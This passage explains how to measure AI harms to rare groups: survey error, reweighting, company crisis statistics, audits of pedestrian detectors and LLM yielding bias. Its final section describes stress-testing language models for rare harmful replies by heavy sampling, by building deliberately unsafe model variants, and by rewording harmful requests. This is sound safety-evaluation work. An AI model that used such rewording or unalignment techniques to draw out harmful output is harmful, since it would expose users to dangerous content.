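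Even the wider interval doesn't account for bias. If the survey reached too few minors because they needed a parent's permission to take part, the interval is centered on the wrong value.

### Travel on foot, by bicycle and by wheelchair

In a travel survey, a sample of households keeps a diary of everyone's trips for a day or so. The diaries record how often, how far and by what means people travel. But people forget short walks, and a parent who fills in a child's diary may not know about a detour on the way home. Household samples also leave out people in nursing homes. Surveys can also undercount travel by small groups. For example, the telephone survey that Jiang used for Michigan may have missed more than half of teenagers' driving.

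Small samples also make estimates imprecise. If a survey includes 70 wheelchair users who average 1.2 outings a day, with a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is 2/√70, or 0.24 outings, which is 20% of the estimate even if all 70 kept perfect diaries.

Roadside counts measure who passes one place at one time, including people on walks they would forget to record. Analysts scale a two-hour weekday count up to a full year using factors from permanent counters, and those factors usually reflect all pedestrians together. Children walk mostly around the school day, so applying the factors to a count taken outside a school at half past eight in term time would greatly overstate how much children walk over the year.

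An observer also has to count a lot of people to see enough members of a small group. If 0.4% of pedestrians use a wheelchair, someone who counts 1,000 people will see about four wheelchair users, and the standard error will be about 50% of the estimate. Reducing it to 10% requires counting about 25,000 pedestrians, of whom about 100 will use a wheelchair.

Video software can count that many, but it makes mistakes. Suppose it recognises 70% of wheelchair users and mislabels 0.5% of other pedestrians, such as people pushing prams. Among 25,000 pedestrians, it would flag 70 of the 100 wheelchair users and about 125 other people, so its count of 195 would be nearly double the true number. Someone could watch the 195 flagged clips in an afternoon and remove the errors, but finding the 30 missed wheelchair users would mean checking the other 24,805 people.

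Analysts can estimate how many cyclists use each street by combining data from a few permanent counters with routes from phone apps. If a counter logs 10,000 cyclists in a week and 200 of them used the app, each app user represents 50 cyclists, so the analyst can multiply app counts by 50 on streets without a counter. But children seldom use such apps, so the estimate could show almost no cyclists on a street that hundreds of children cycle along to school.

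Nobody measures encounters between wheelchair users and robotaxis directly, so an outsider has to multiply several estimates. Here is an invented city:

| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users in the city | 6,000 | 10% |
| Outings per person per day | 1.2 | 20% |
| Street crossings per outing | 4 | 15% |
| Crossings with a robotaxi close by | 1 in 100 | 20% |

Multiplying these figures by 365 days gives about 105,000 encounters a year. If the errors are independent, the combined standard error is √(0.10² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.20²), or 34%, and the interval runs from about 54,000 to 203,000. The product could be wrong by nearly a factor of two in either direction, even though none of the four estimates is especially bad.

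The last row is also the most likely to be biased, because the only available figure would probably describe pedestrians in general. If wheelchair users keep to quieter streets, the real figure for them could be 1 in 200, and the standard error of 20% doesn't account for that. Kraemer and Benton avoided these problems by using only the first row and dividing deaths by years of wheelchair use, but their method doesn't measure the danger per crossing.

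### Why surveys overstate rare groups

Surveys produce the same kind of error as the video software. Suppose 0.5% of a chatbot's users belong to some group. In a survey, 90% of members say they belong, but 1% of non-members also say so because they misread the question or clicked at random. Among 100,000 respondents, 450 of the 500 members answer yes, along with 995 of the 99,500 non-members. Of the 1,445 people counted, 31% belong to the group. The survey overstates the group's exposure 2.9 times, and a harm rate calculated from it is too low by the same factor.

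An analyst who knows both error rates can undo the damage. If *s* is the share of members who say yes and *f* the share of everyone else who does:

true share = (observed share − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*) = (1.445% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) = 0.5%

The correction is very sensitive to *f*. From the same survey, an analyst would estimate a true share of 0.72% if they assumed *f* was 0.8%, 0.28% if 1.2%, and zero if 1.445%. In the last case, the survey would be expected to give the same result even if the group did not exist.

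Misclassified people also distort what a survey finds about the group's behaviour. Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner, in *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys*, give the example of a US survey of 19,500 citizens and 500 non-citizens in which 0.1% of the citizens tick the wrong box. About 19 citizens are then counted as non-citizens. If 70% of citizens vote and no non-citizens do, the survey will appear to show 13 non-citizen voters. Ansolabehere and his colleagues argue that such errors fully explain an earlier finding that some non-citizens vote. The researchers who reported that finding disagree, but the same arithmetic applies to any rare group.

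Asking the question twice helps to screen out people who say yes by mistake. In the panel survey that Ansolabehere and colleagues examined, 85 people said in both 2010 and 2012 that they were not citizens, and none had a valid vote in 2010. Another 20 had called themselves citizens in 2010 and non-citizens in 2012, and three of those had voted. In the invented chatbot survey, counting only people who say yes twice would leave 405 members and about 10 other people, if mistakes on the two occasions are independent. The count would then be 17% too low instead of nearly three times the true number. Teenagers who give the same joke answer both times would still be counted.

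Comparing survey results with outside data can expose errors that repetition misses. In *The issue with analyzing small groups in large-N surveys*, Soler found that 53% of the blood donors in a large US election survey were men, compared with 46% in figures from America's Blood Centers. Black people were 13.5% of the survey's crime victims but 26% of victims in FBI data. The second gap is harder to interpret because the FBI figures depend on which crimes reach the police.

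Surveys can also understate a group's size when members are too embarrassed to say they belong. The group in the chatbot example is so small that false claims outnumber concealed memberships whenever *f* is above about 0.05%. If a group makes up 16% of users and a quarter of its members conceal their membership, *f* would have to be nearly 5% for false claims to equal concealed memberships. Overstatement is therefore the main danger for very rare groups, while concealment matters more for larger ones.

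### Surveys of minors who use chatbots

Teenagers' use of chatbots is common enough for an ordinary survey to measure. In autumn 2025, McClain, Anderson and colleagues surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 for the Pew Research Center report *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026). Of these teenagers, 64% used chatbots and 12% had gone to one for emotional support or advice. Only 51% of their parents said that their teenager used chatbots, and 28% weren't sure. An analyst who counted only the parents who said yes would underestimate the number of teenage users by about a fifth.

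The margin of error for the whole sample is 3.3 percentage points. The US has roughly 21.5 million people aged 13 to 17, so 12% is about 2.6 million teenagers. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 2.1 to 3.0 million.

The survey is much less informative about small groups of teenagers. McClain and colleagues had too few Asian teenagers to report on them separately. A group that makes up 1% of teenagers would have about 15 members in the sample, and the margin of error on their chatbot use would be roughly 30 points. Using the national average instead can also be far off. Among all teenagers, 12% had sought emotional support from a chatbot, compared with 21% of Black teenagers and 8% of White teenagers, so the average would understate Black teenagers' exposure by more than 40%.

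Pew's contractor recruited teenagers through their parents, and the results represent only those who live with their parents. That excludes some of the most vulnerable teenagers, including many who are in foster care, in detention or homeless. The response rate was 1.2% after allowing for everyone who refused to join the panel, dropped out of it or ignored the invitation. The families who took part could therefore differ considerably from those who did not, though a low response rate does not by itself make the results wrong.

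The survey question and the harm records must also cover the same period. According to EMARKETER's *Nearly half of teens use AI chatbots at least once a week*, Pew found that 46% of teenagers use chatbots weekly. Dividing one week's harms by the 64% who use chatbots at all would give a weekly rate about 28% too low.

Younger children are harder to survey. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) describes the psychologist Mitch Prinstein's survey of more than 2,000 middle schoolers in one US state. He told NPR that more than half used chatbots, and that they did so "for reasons they would not share with their parents and teachers". If that is right, parents' answers will be least reliable for the most personal uses, which matter most for harm. The figures come from an interview and describe a single state, so they are weak evidence about children elsewhere.

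A survey of people already in a vulnerable group cannot show how large the group is. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) covers 202 people, of whom 95% had received a mental health diagnosis at some point and 52% had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. The 52% does not apply to chatbot users in general. The survey can still help check other ways of counting. About 15% of the participants had received no professional mental health care in the past year, so an estimate of exposure from clinic records would have missed them.

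None of these surveys measures what share of a chatbot's use comes from minors. Suppose minors are 5% of users but each sends twice as many messages as an adult. They then send 0.10/(0.10 + 0.95), or 9.5%, of all messages. An outsider can ask teenagers how often they use a chatbot, but few people could say how many messages they sent last month.

Companies could do better, but their published figures have the same gaps. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that users under 35 still sent the largest share of messages and that older users were catching up. It gives no figure for minors and excludes enterprise and education accounts. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of an earlier OpenAI study, puts the share of messages from users aged 18 to 25 at 46%. That study relied on self-reported ages, so messages from a 15-year-old who claimed to be 18 would have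 counted toward the 46%.

OpenAI now also predicts which accounts belong to minors. Adults misclassified as minors can correct the mistake with a selfie, according to OpenAI. Teenagers misclassified as adults have little reason to complain. Corrections will therefore remove adults from the count of minors but rarely add missing teenagers, which could turn an overcount into an undercount.

### Reweighting a survey to census counts

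Survey researchers correct for uneven sampling by giving each respondent a weight. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (Dagdoug and Haziza, 2026) explains the standard method, in which the weight is one divided by the person's chance of selection. A teenager who had a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection represents 10,000 teenagers. To estimate the number of chatbot users, researchers add up the weights of the respondents who use chatbots.

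This gives the right answer on average, provided everyone in the population had some chance of being selected. Weighting can't represent people who had no chance, such as those without home internet in a web survey. Pew's contractor avoids that gap by supplying internet access to panel members who need it, but it can't include teenagers who don't live with a parent.

Weights also work badly when the survey includes only two or three people of a given kind, because each of them then stands for a large part of the population. *Multilevel regression and poststratification* deals with this in two steps. The analyst first divides the population into cells, such as 13-year-olds in rural Ohio, and fits a model to the survey that predicts the chance of use in each cell:

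log odds of use = baseline + effect of age + effect of place + effects of other traits

A cell with few respondents borrows information from similar cells, through the shrinkage that a later section explains. The analyst then multiplies each cell's predicted use by the number of people the census finds there, and adds up the results. With invented numbers for a state with a million teenagers:

| Teenagers | Share of survey | Predicted use | Census count | Estimated users |
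|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–14, city | 10% | 20% | 240,000 | 48,000 |
| 13–14, rural | 5% | 10% | 160,000 | 16,000 |
| 15–17, city | 65% | 40% | 360,000 | 144,000 |
| 15–17, rural | 20% | 30% | 240,000 | 72,000 |

The survey included too many older teenagers from cities, who use the chatbot most. If the analyst averaged the answers without reweighting them, the estimate would be 34.5%, or 345,000 users. After reweighting, the estimate is 280,000.

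The method can correct only for traits that appear in both the survey and the census, which often rules out the trait that matters most. For example, no census counts distressed teenagers, and the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual survey, asks whether people have serious difficulty walking or climbing stairs but not whether they use a wheelchair.

Suppose that in one cell 10% of teenagers are distressed, and that 60% of them use the chatbot, compared with 20% of the others. Then 24% of the whole cell uses it, and a quarter of the users are distressed. Now suppose distressed teenagers are half as likely as others to answer the survey. The survey estimate of overall use will be 22%, which is close enough for most purposes, but the estimated distressed share of users will be 14% instead of 25%. Reweighting by age and place doesn't correct this error, because it occurs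 within the cell. An analyst who used 14% as *p* would report a rate ratio for distressed teenagers twice the true one.

One remedy is to take the number of distressed teenagers in each cell from a health survey with better coverage and treat it as if it were a census count. The analyst then needs to include the health survey's errors in the final interval. If no such survey exists, the analyst can repeat the calculation with different assumptions about who didn't respond.

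### Company figures on users in crisis

People in a mental health crisis are both a rare group and one that surveys reach badly. Companies have an advantage here because they can examine the conversations themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave these estimates in October 2025:

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week, at 800 million users |
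|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The Australian Psychological Society published the conversions to numbers of people in the first two rows. One person can show several of these signs, so adding the rows would count some people more than once. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

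OpenAI says that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve. As with a survey of a rare group, setting the software to catch enough of the real cases also produces some false alarms. Two invented examples show how much these errors could matter. If 0.10% of users showed signs of suicidal planning, and the software caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 0.07% of everyone else, it would flag 0.15% of users. It would flag the same share if 0.25% of users showed signs, and it caught half of them and wrongly flagged 0.025% of everyone else. The number of people showing signs each week would be 800,000 in the first example and 2 million in the second.

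A weekly figure also can't show how many people are in crisis over a year. The yearly number must lie between 1.2 million, if the same people appeared every week, and about 62 million, if every week brought entirely different people. OpenAI could narrow this range by following accounts over time.

Later updates have not replaced the shares. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the number of weekly users above 900 million. Applying the old 0.15% share to that number gives 1.35 million people a week, but the increase comes only from growth in users. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published that May, reports better results on safety tests but gives no new estimate of how many users are in crisis.

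Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, used software to examine about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in roughly 1 in 300. Sampling error is tiny because that is about 5,000 conversations. The main uncertainty is whether the software classified the conversations correctly.

One in 300 is 0.33%, about twice the ChatGPT figure, but the two aren't directly comparable because Anthropic counted conversations instead of users, and severe vulnerability is broader than suicidal planning. If users average five conversations a week, the share of users who are vulnerable could be 1.7%, with each showing it in one conversation, or 0.33%, with each showing it in all five.

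### Why a share of users in distress is not a harm rate

OpenAI's 0.15% figure is an estimate of how many people in one vulnerable group use ChatGPT in a week. It is a value for *p*, with weekly users as the unit of exposure. It does not measure how ChatGPT replied to those people or what happened to them afterwards.

Test results cannot fill that gap, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. In the October 2025 tests, 91% of the new model's replies to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm met OpenAI's standards. It would be invalid to multiply the other 9% by 1.2 million and conclude that ChatGPT fails about 108,000 people a week.

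OpenAI also estimated that the share of replies to users with suicidal thoughts that broke its rules had fallen by 65% in actual use. It did not publish the rate before or after, so the fall could have been from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. Replies that break the rules can lead to harm, but most may injure nobody.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, has a similar limit. The researchers also looked for conversations that could leave someone with false beliefs about reality, and rated this potential as severe in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. This rate is closer to a measure of harm than a count of vulnerable users is, because it depends partly on what Claude wrote. But Anthropic says it cannot confirm harm from snapshots of conversations. A user may have ignored Claude or already held the same beliefs.

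Sharma and colleagues also found that conversations with moderate or severe potential of this and related kinds became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They found this trend in conversations that users chose to rate, and they note that a change in who gives ratings could have produced it.

The share of users in distress is also not evidence that a chatbot caused the distress. People have suicidal thoughts whether or not they use chatbots, and some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users will mention such thoughts to it. The 0.15% could rise while fewer people came to harm if ChatGPT became better at helping people talk about these thoughts. It could also fall while more of them died if ChatGPT responded coldly and they stopped confiding in it.

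Even with a correct *p* and complete records of deaths, the rate ratio would not show whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of the ChatGPT users who die by suicide in a given week had shown signs of suicidal planning to it that week. With *b* set to 1, the rate ratio is (0.6/0.4) ÷ (0.0015/0.9985), or about 1,000. People who plan suicide are far more likely to die by it, and that alone could account for almost all of the ratio.

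Collecting reports from people who believe a chatbot harmed them does not solve this either. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) describes 185 such reports, 102 of which mention delusions. Dividing 102 by the 560,000 ChatGPT users a week who show signs of psychosis or mania would give a meaningless figure of 0.02%, because the reports and the users do not cover the same people or period, and nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported.

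Establishing cause requires a controlled comparison, such as giving an update to a random half of users. The company would need to follow everyone in both halves. Following only the users its software flags would be less reliable, because a version that encourages people to talk would also change who gets flagged.

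## Testing the system directly on each group

A company that follows both halves of its users has to wait for some of them to be harmed. An auditor can get an answer sooner by giving the system test cases from each group and counting its mistakes. This *disparity audit* needs no usage figures, because the auditor chooses how many cases to test from each group.

To test a pedestrian detector, which is software that finds people in camera images, the auditor starts with street photographs. Annotators draw a box around every pedestrian and note which group the person appears to belong to. The auditor then runs the detector, which draws its own boxes. A pedestrian counts as detected if one of the detector's boxes overlaps the annotators' box enough, which usually means that the area the two boxes share is at least half of the total area they cover. The *miss rate* is the share of pedestrians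 that the detector misses.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector misses 120 of 400 children and 600 of 4,000 adults. The miss rates are 30% and 15%, a difference of 15 percentage points and a ratio of 2. These rates don't depend on what share of pedestrians are children, either in the test (9% here) or on real streets. Testing another 3,600 children would make the estimate of their miss rate more precise without biasing it. But the cases tested in each group have to resemble the ones the system will encounter in use. If the auditor photographed the children in a sunny playground and the adults on unlit roads, the comparison would measure the effect of lighting as well as age.

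### Early audits of skin tone and age

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, tested eight versions of two widely used detectors on pedestrians with lighter and darker skin. The images came from BDD100K, a large US driving dataset. They left out anyone whose bounding box covered fewer than 10,000 pixels, because annotators often disagreed about the skin tone of smaller figures. That left 487 people in the test images, 100 of them with darker skin.

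They scored the detectors by *average precision*, which falls when a detector misses people or reports people who aren't there. When a detector's box had to overlap the correct box by at least 75%, the average score was 67.1% for lighter-skinned pedestrians and 55.9% for darker-skinned ones. When the required overlap was 50%, the scores were 92.0% and 91.4%. The detectors therefore drew less accurate boxes around people with darker skin but found them almost as often. A car needs accurate boxes to judge where a person is, but missing the person is much more dangerous than slightly misplacing the box.

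Chance could also explain the larger gap. The researchers calculated that a single detector's score for the darker-skinned group could be off by 17 points. They were somewhat reassured to find the gap in every detector and in the larger training set. But all eight detectors were tested on the same 100 people, so an unlucky sample would have affected them all.

In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, Brandão (2019) compared how often 33 detectors, mostly of older designs, missed children and adults. The 24 most accurate detectors all missed children more often, by a factor of 1.4 on average. Brandão alone labelled the photographs, which were not taken from cars, and only about 41 of the 589 people in them were children.

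The best detector in that audit had one of the more troubling gaps, missing children nearly twice as often as adults. It still found more children than the next-best detector did, so a company that chose the detector with the smallest gap could miss more children.

### Eight detectors and 591 children

In a much larger audit, *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested eight deep-learning detectors on 8,311 images from four datasets: CityPersons, the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons, and BDD100K. Two annotators independently labelled pedestrians as children or adults, and an arbitrator helped settle disagreements. The annotators labelled only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them. Their agreement on age ranged from 0.83 to 0.93, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Of the 20,115 people with an age label, 591 were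 children.

On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. The table shows four of the eight detectors.

| Detector | Children missed | Adults missed | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 26.1% | 5.2% | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| YOLOX | 42.5% | 12.6% | 29.8 | 3.4 |
| CSP | 50.4% | 37.7% | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| PRNet | 61.3% | 44.7% | 16.6 | 1.4 |
| Average of all eight | 43.9% | 23.8% | 20.1 | 1.8 |

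Faster R-CNN missed a smaller share of children than any other detector, but it has one of the highest ratios because it missed so few adults. CSP looks the fairest by either measure, yet it missed nearly twice as many children as Faster R-CNN.

The comparison of day with night also depends on whether one uses differences or ratios. The average miss rate for children rose from 41.3% in daytime images to 63.2% at night, and the rate for adults rose from 18.8% to 37.7%. The difference grew from 22.5 to 25.5 points, and Li and colleagues conclude that darkness worsens the bias, but the ratio fell from 2.2 to 1.7. The published percentages imply that only 71 children appeared in the night images, so neither change is well established.

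Size probably explains much of the gap between children and adults, because detectors struggle with small figures. Size may also cause the audit to understate the gap. A person's height in an image is proportional to their real height divided by their distance from the camera. If an adult 1.8 metres tall appears 50 pixels tall from 60 metres away, a child 1.2 metres tall appears 50 pixels tall from 40 metres away. If the audit left out anyone shorter than 50 pixels, it would include such adults between 40 and 60 metres away but no such children. If distant people are harder to detect, the gap in detection between a child and an adult standing side by side is larger than the published one.

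*Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026), which describes a system for spotting children at work, cites two recent studies as confirming that children are harder to detect than adults.

The skin-tone result is less stable. In August 2023, the first version of Li and colleagues' paper reported that detectors missed darker-skinned pedestrians 7.52 percentage points more often than lighter-skinned ones, and press coverage still repeats that number. In later versions, the detectors missed 30.15% of lighter-skinned pedestrians and 29.71% of darker-skinned ones, a gap of 0.44 points in the opposite direction.

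Averaging a different selection of these eight detectors could not produce a gap of 7.52 points, because no detector in the later results has a gap of more than four points in either direction. The miss rates themselves must be different, but the published numbers don't show whether the images, the detectors or the scoring changed. One later version still lists significant bias across skin-tone groups among its findings, just before it gives the gap as 0.44 points. That statement seems to be left over from the first version.

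The later figure is more believable because it covers 3,513 people with skin-tone labels, seven times as many as in Wilson and colleagues' test images, and it agrees with their result at the same 50% overlap. The figure is an average, and results varied by detector. Three general-purpose detectors missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 points. Three pedestrian detectors missed darker-skinned people more often, by up to 3.4 points, but chance could explain those gaps.

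### Posture, hidden legs and newer detectors

Besides age and skin tone, posture and *occlusion* (when something hides part of the person) can affect detection. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) examined both in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, using about 195,000 pedestrians from 31 European cities and eight detectors, including three versions of YOLOv12, a general-purpose detector. The dataset already recorded the position and visibility of 17 points on each body, such as the knees and elbows, so software could assign the posture and occlusion labels.

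On average, the detectors' miss rate was 21 percentage points higher when an ankle, knee or hip was hidden than when it was visible. The increase was 12 points for a wrist, elbow or shoulder and 5 points for an eye, an ear or the nose. The miss rate was also 6.8 points higher for people with their legs together, who are usually standing still, than for people with their legs apart or bent. It was 3.0 points higher for people seen from the side, as people crossing the road usually are, than for people facing the car.

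These findings matter for children because parked cars easily hide their legs. The nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica came out from between two vehicles. The findings may also matter for wheelchair users, but the researchers did not test that group.

A detector attaches a confidence score to every box, and engineers choose a threshold below which the system ignores the box. All the figures above are for a threshold of 0.25. With no threshold, the largest YOLOv12 model missed 5.5% of pedestrians, and the gap between people with their legs together and apart was 4.6 points. At a threshold of 0.75, it missed 51.3%, and the gap was 15.7 points. Two auditors using different thresholds could test the same detector on the same images and report gaps that differ by a factor of three. A low threshold also makes the car brake for more things that aren't people.

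Newer detectors are not always better at this task. At the 0.25 threshold, the largest YOLOv12 model missed 18.9% of pedestrians, while Cascade R-CNN, an older design trained specifically on pedestrians, missed 5.6%.

A finding about a small group can easily change as others repeat it. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite Wilson and colleagues for 2.8% lower precision on darker-skinned people in low light, but the original paper reports a gap of 2.8 points for day and night images combined. At night, the darker-skinned group, which contained only 15 people, scored higher than the lighter-skinned group.

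### Disabled pedestrians

An auditor can't calculate a miss rate for wheelchair users from images that label them only as pedestrians. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, point out that well-known driving datasets, including KITTI, Cityscapes and Waymo's public dataset, don't distinguish people with mobility aids from other pedestrians. So they recorded their own dataset of more than 28,000 images showing people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes.

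The dataset is less varied than its number of images suggests. Liu and colleagues filmed everything in one car park on one day, from a pole four metres high, with three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes. Graduate students played the users. A detector that does well on these images may still fail on a different wheelchair, or when the camera is mounted at the height of a car.

They trained seven detectors on part of the footage and tested them on the rest. The best average precision was 73.9% at 50% overlap. The score falls both when a detector misses people and when it confuses any of nine categories, such as someone in a wheelchair and someone pushing an empty one, so this result doesn't mean the detector missed a quarter of the people. Many of those confusions would be harmless for a car that only has to avoid hitting people.

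*Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) tests whether software can tell manual wheelchairs from powered ones, for use in accessible automated vehicles. Every model recognised powered wheelchairs less often than manual ones. The test contained only 47 images of powered wheelchairs. The researchers had already removed 75 images from the PMMA dataset that were labelled "powered", because PMMA describes those wheelchairs as self-propelled. When a group has so few test images, that many labelling mistakes could decide the result.

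After a self-driving car detects a disabled pedestrian, it must still decide whether to stop. Some researchers propose using language models to make such decisions. Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*. They wrote descriptions of 3,157 real street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross, then made versions of each that differed only in the words used for the pedestrian, such as "blind" or "wheelchair user". They asked each model whether the car should stop.

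All four models stopped least often for pedestrians described as paralysed. Qwen-3 stopped for them 10% of the time, compared with about 70% for its median group. Llama-3.1 stopped for them 95% of the time, compared with at least 99.6% for every other disability group. The scenes were otherwise identical, so the added description must have caused the difference. But a camera doesn't supply the word "paralysed", and a model may take it to mean that the person can't step into the road. The result is a good reason to test any car that relies on such a model, but it is poor evidence of how often today's robotaxis fail to yield.

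Yoldas and colleagues couldn't photograph the same scene with different people in it, so they tested models that work from images differently. They asked each model whether the pedestrian wanted to cross and needed the car to stop. If the model answered yes to both, they asked it separately whether the car should stop and which group the pedestrian belonged to. This method needs no human labels, but it compares groups as the model identifies them, correctly or not. LLaVA-NeXT almost never chose to stop for anyone, with a median of 1%, which is a more basic failure than bias.

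### From a missed frame to an injury

None of these audits measures harm. They tested publicly available research models, whereas a robotaxi may combine several cameras with *lidar*, which measures distances with laser pulses. The detection audits scored models on one image at a time. The audits of age and skin tone included only people who were large and mostly unobstructed in the image, and human annotators judged each person's group by appearance.

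For collisions that happen because a car fails to detect someone, the link between detection and harm is:

expected harm = encounters × chance of missing the person throughout × chance that nothing else prevents the collision × severity

"Throughout" means in every frame until it is too late to brake or steer away. A single-image audit measures the chance of missing the person in one frame, which can be very different from the chance of missing them in every frame. Suppose a detector misses 40% of children and 20% of adults in any one frame, and a car has ten frames to detect each person. The table shows three invented patterns that fit those miss rates.

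| Pattern of misses | Children missed in all ten frames | Adults missed in all ten frames | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misses a person in every frame or in none | 40% | 20% | 2 |
| Every frame is an independent chance | 0.01% | 0.00001% | 1,024 |
| The detector misses 1% of each group in every frame, and frames are independent for everyone else | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0 |

In the second pattern, the chance of missing a child in all ten frames is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500. For an adult, it is 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million. The car is therefore 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely to miss the child. Each additional frame doubles this ratio while making the car safer for both groups.

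In the third pattern, a few people are very hard to detect, perhaps because they wear dark clothes against a dark background. The detector soon finds everyone else, so almost all the people it misses throughout are these few. If they are equally common among children and adults, both groups are missed throughout at about the same rate, despite the twofold gap in the audit. If they were twice as common among adults, the ratio of the children's rate to the adults' would be about 0.5, and anyone relying on an audit that showed worse detection of children would be wrong about which group is missed throughout more often.

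In real driving, a detector's mistakes from one frame to the next are neither completely persistent nor independent. Frames taken a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, so the detector will tend to repeat its mistakes. But as the car approaches, the person looks larger and the viewing angle changes, so those mistakes may not persist. Brandão notes that a car has more chances to detect someone than an audit of still photographs allows, and that the bias in real accidents will therefore probably differ from the bias he measured.

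An auditor can measure the second term of the formula directly, without usage data, by running the system on video and checking whether it detects each person early enough for the car to stop. Track tests cover more, because the car has to detect a mannequin, brake and stop in time, but a mannequin in an empty lane leaves out most of what makes streets difficult.

The remaining terms can differ between groups too. Lidar may detect someone the camera missed. An alert adult may jump out of the way, while a blind pedestrian may not know the car is coming. A parent may pull a child back. The same impact may injure an older person more severely.

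Cars also hit people they have detected. The Waymo car in Santa Monica braked before it hit the girl, so its software had responded to something in its path. Suppose a fleet fails to detect 40 children per million encounters in time, and 20 adults, and 10% of those failures lead to a collision. Missed detections then cause four hits per million encounters with children and two per million with adults. Suppose the cars also hit eight people per million encounters in each group because they stepped out too suddenly for any car to stop. The totals are 12 and 10, so the cars miss children twice as often as adults but hit them 1.2 times as often. If 25% of the hits on children and 20% of those on adults cause serious injury, the cars seriously injure three children and two adults per million encounters with each group, a ratio of 1.5.

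An audit gap is therefore a reason to look for a difference in harm, and it helps engineers find what to fix, but it can't replace the rate ratio. Estimating the total number of injured children would also require the first term, encounters, which wasn't needed for the audit.

### Rare harmful replies from language models

Chatbot audits have a similar problem, because a test usually samples one reply to each prompt and the dangerous reply may come once in 10,000 tries. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely reply, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests.

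Sampling 10,000 replies to every prompt is expensive, so they used *importance sampling*. They altered the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful replies much more often. They then sampled from the unsafe version and corrected for the change by giving each harmful reply a weight:

weight = probability of the reply from the original model ÷ probability of the reply from the unsafe version

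The estimated probability of harm is the sum of these weights divided by the number of samples. In an invented example, the original model gives one particular harmful reply with probability 0.0001, and the unsafe version gives it with probability 0.2. Among 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 100 will be that reply, each with a weight of 0.0005. These weights sum to 0.05, and dividing by 500 recovers 0.0001. If the 500 samples came from the original model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none of them was that reply.

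In the researchers' tests, this method matched the results of ordinary sampling using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to a company's closed model. It also relies on another language model to judge which replies are harmful. If that second model handled teenage slang badly, the estimates would be less accurate for teenagers than for adults.

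Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated much smaller probabilities, down to one in a billion. They trained a modified copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, without needing any examples of the event to start from. For one set of events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, after accounting for training.

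The estimates are still rough. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, in either direction, in 95% of runs. Errors that large could easily hide a threefold difference between two groups. The researchers also chose events whose true probability they could check, such as the appearance of particular words, so the method's accuracy on harmful advice has not been shown.

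Both methods estimate the chance of a bad output for a given prompt, and that chance can depend heavily on the wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the chatbot. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful reply was about 1 in 8 million for the original wording and 28% for the worst rewording. People of different ages or with different first languages often word their questions differently, so their risks may differ too.

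A group's harm rate therefore depends on what its members send:

harm rate per prompt = sum over all prompts of (share of the group's prompts × probability of a harmful reply)

Suppose a chatbot replies harmfully to one in a million questions in formal language and one in a thousand in slang. If 1% of adults' questions and 10% of teenagers' questions are in slang, the rate of harmful replies is about 11 per million for adults and 101 per million for teenagers, or about nine times as high. The chatbot treats a question the same way whoever sends it, so an auditor who tested both groups with the same half-and-half mix of formal and slang questions would find equal rates.

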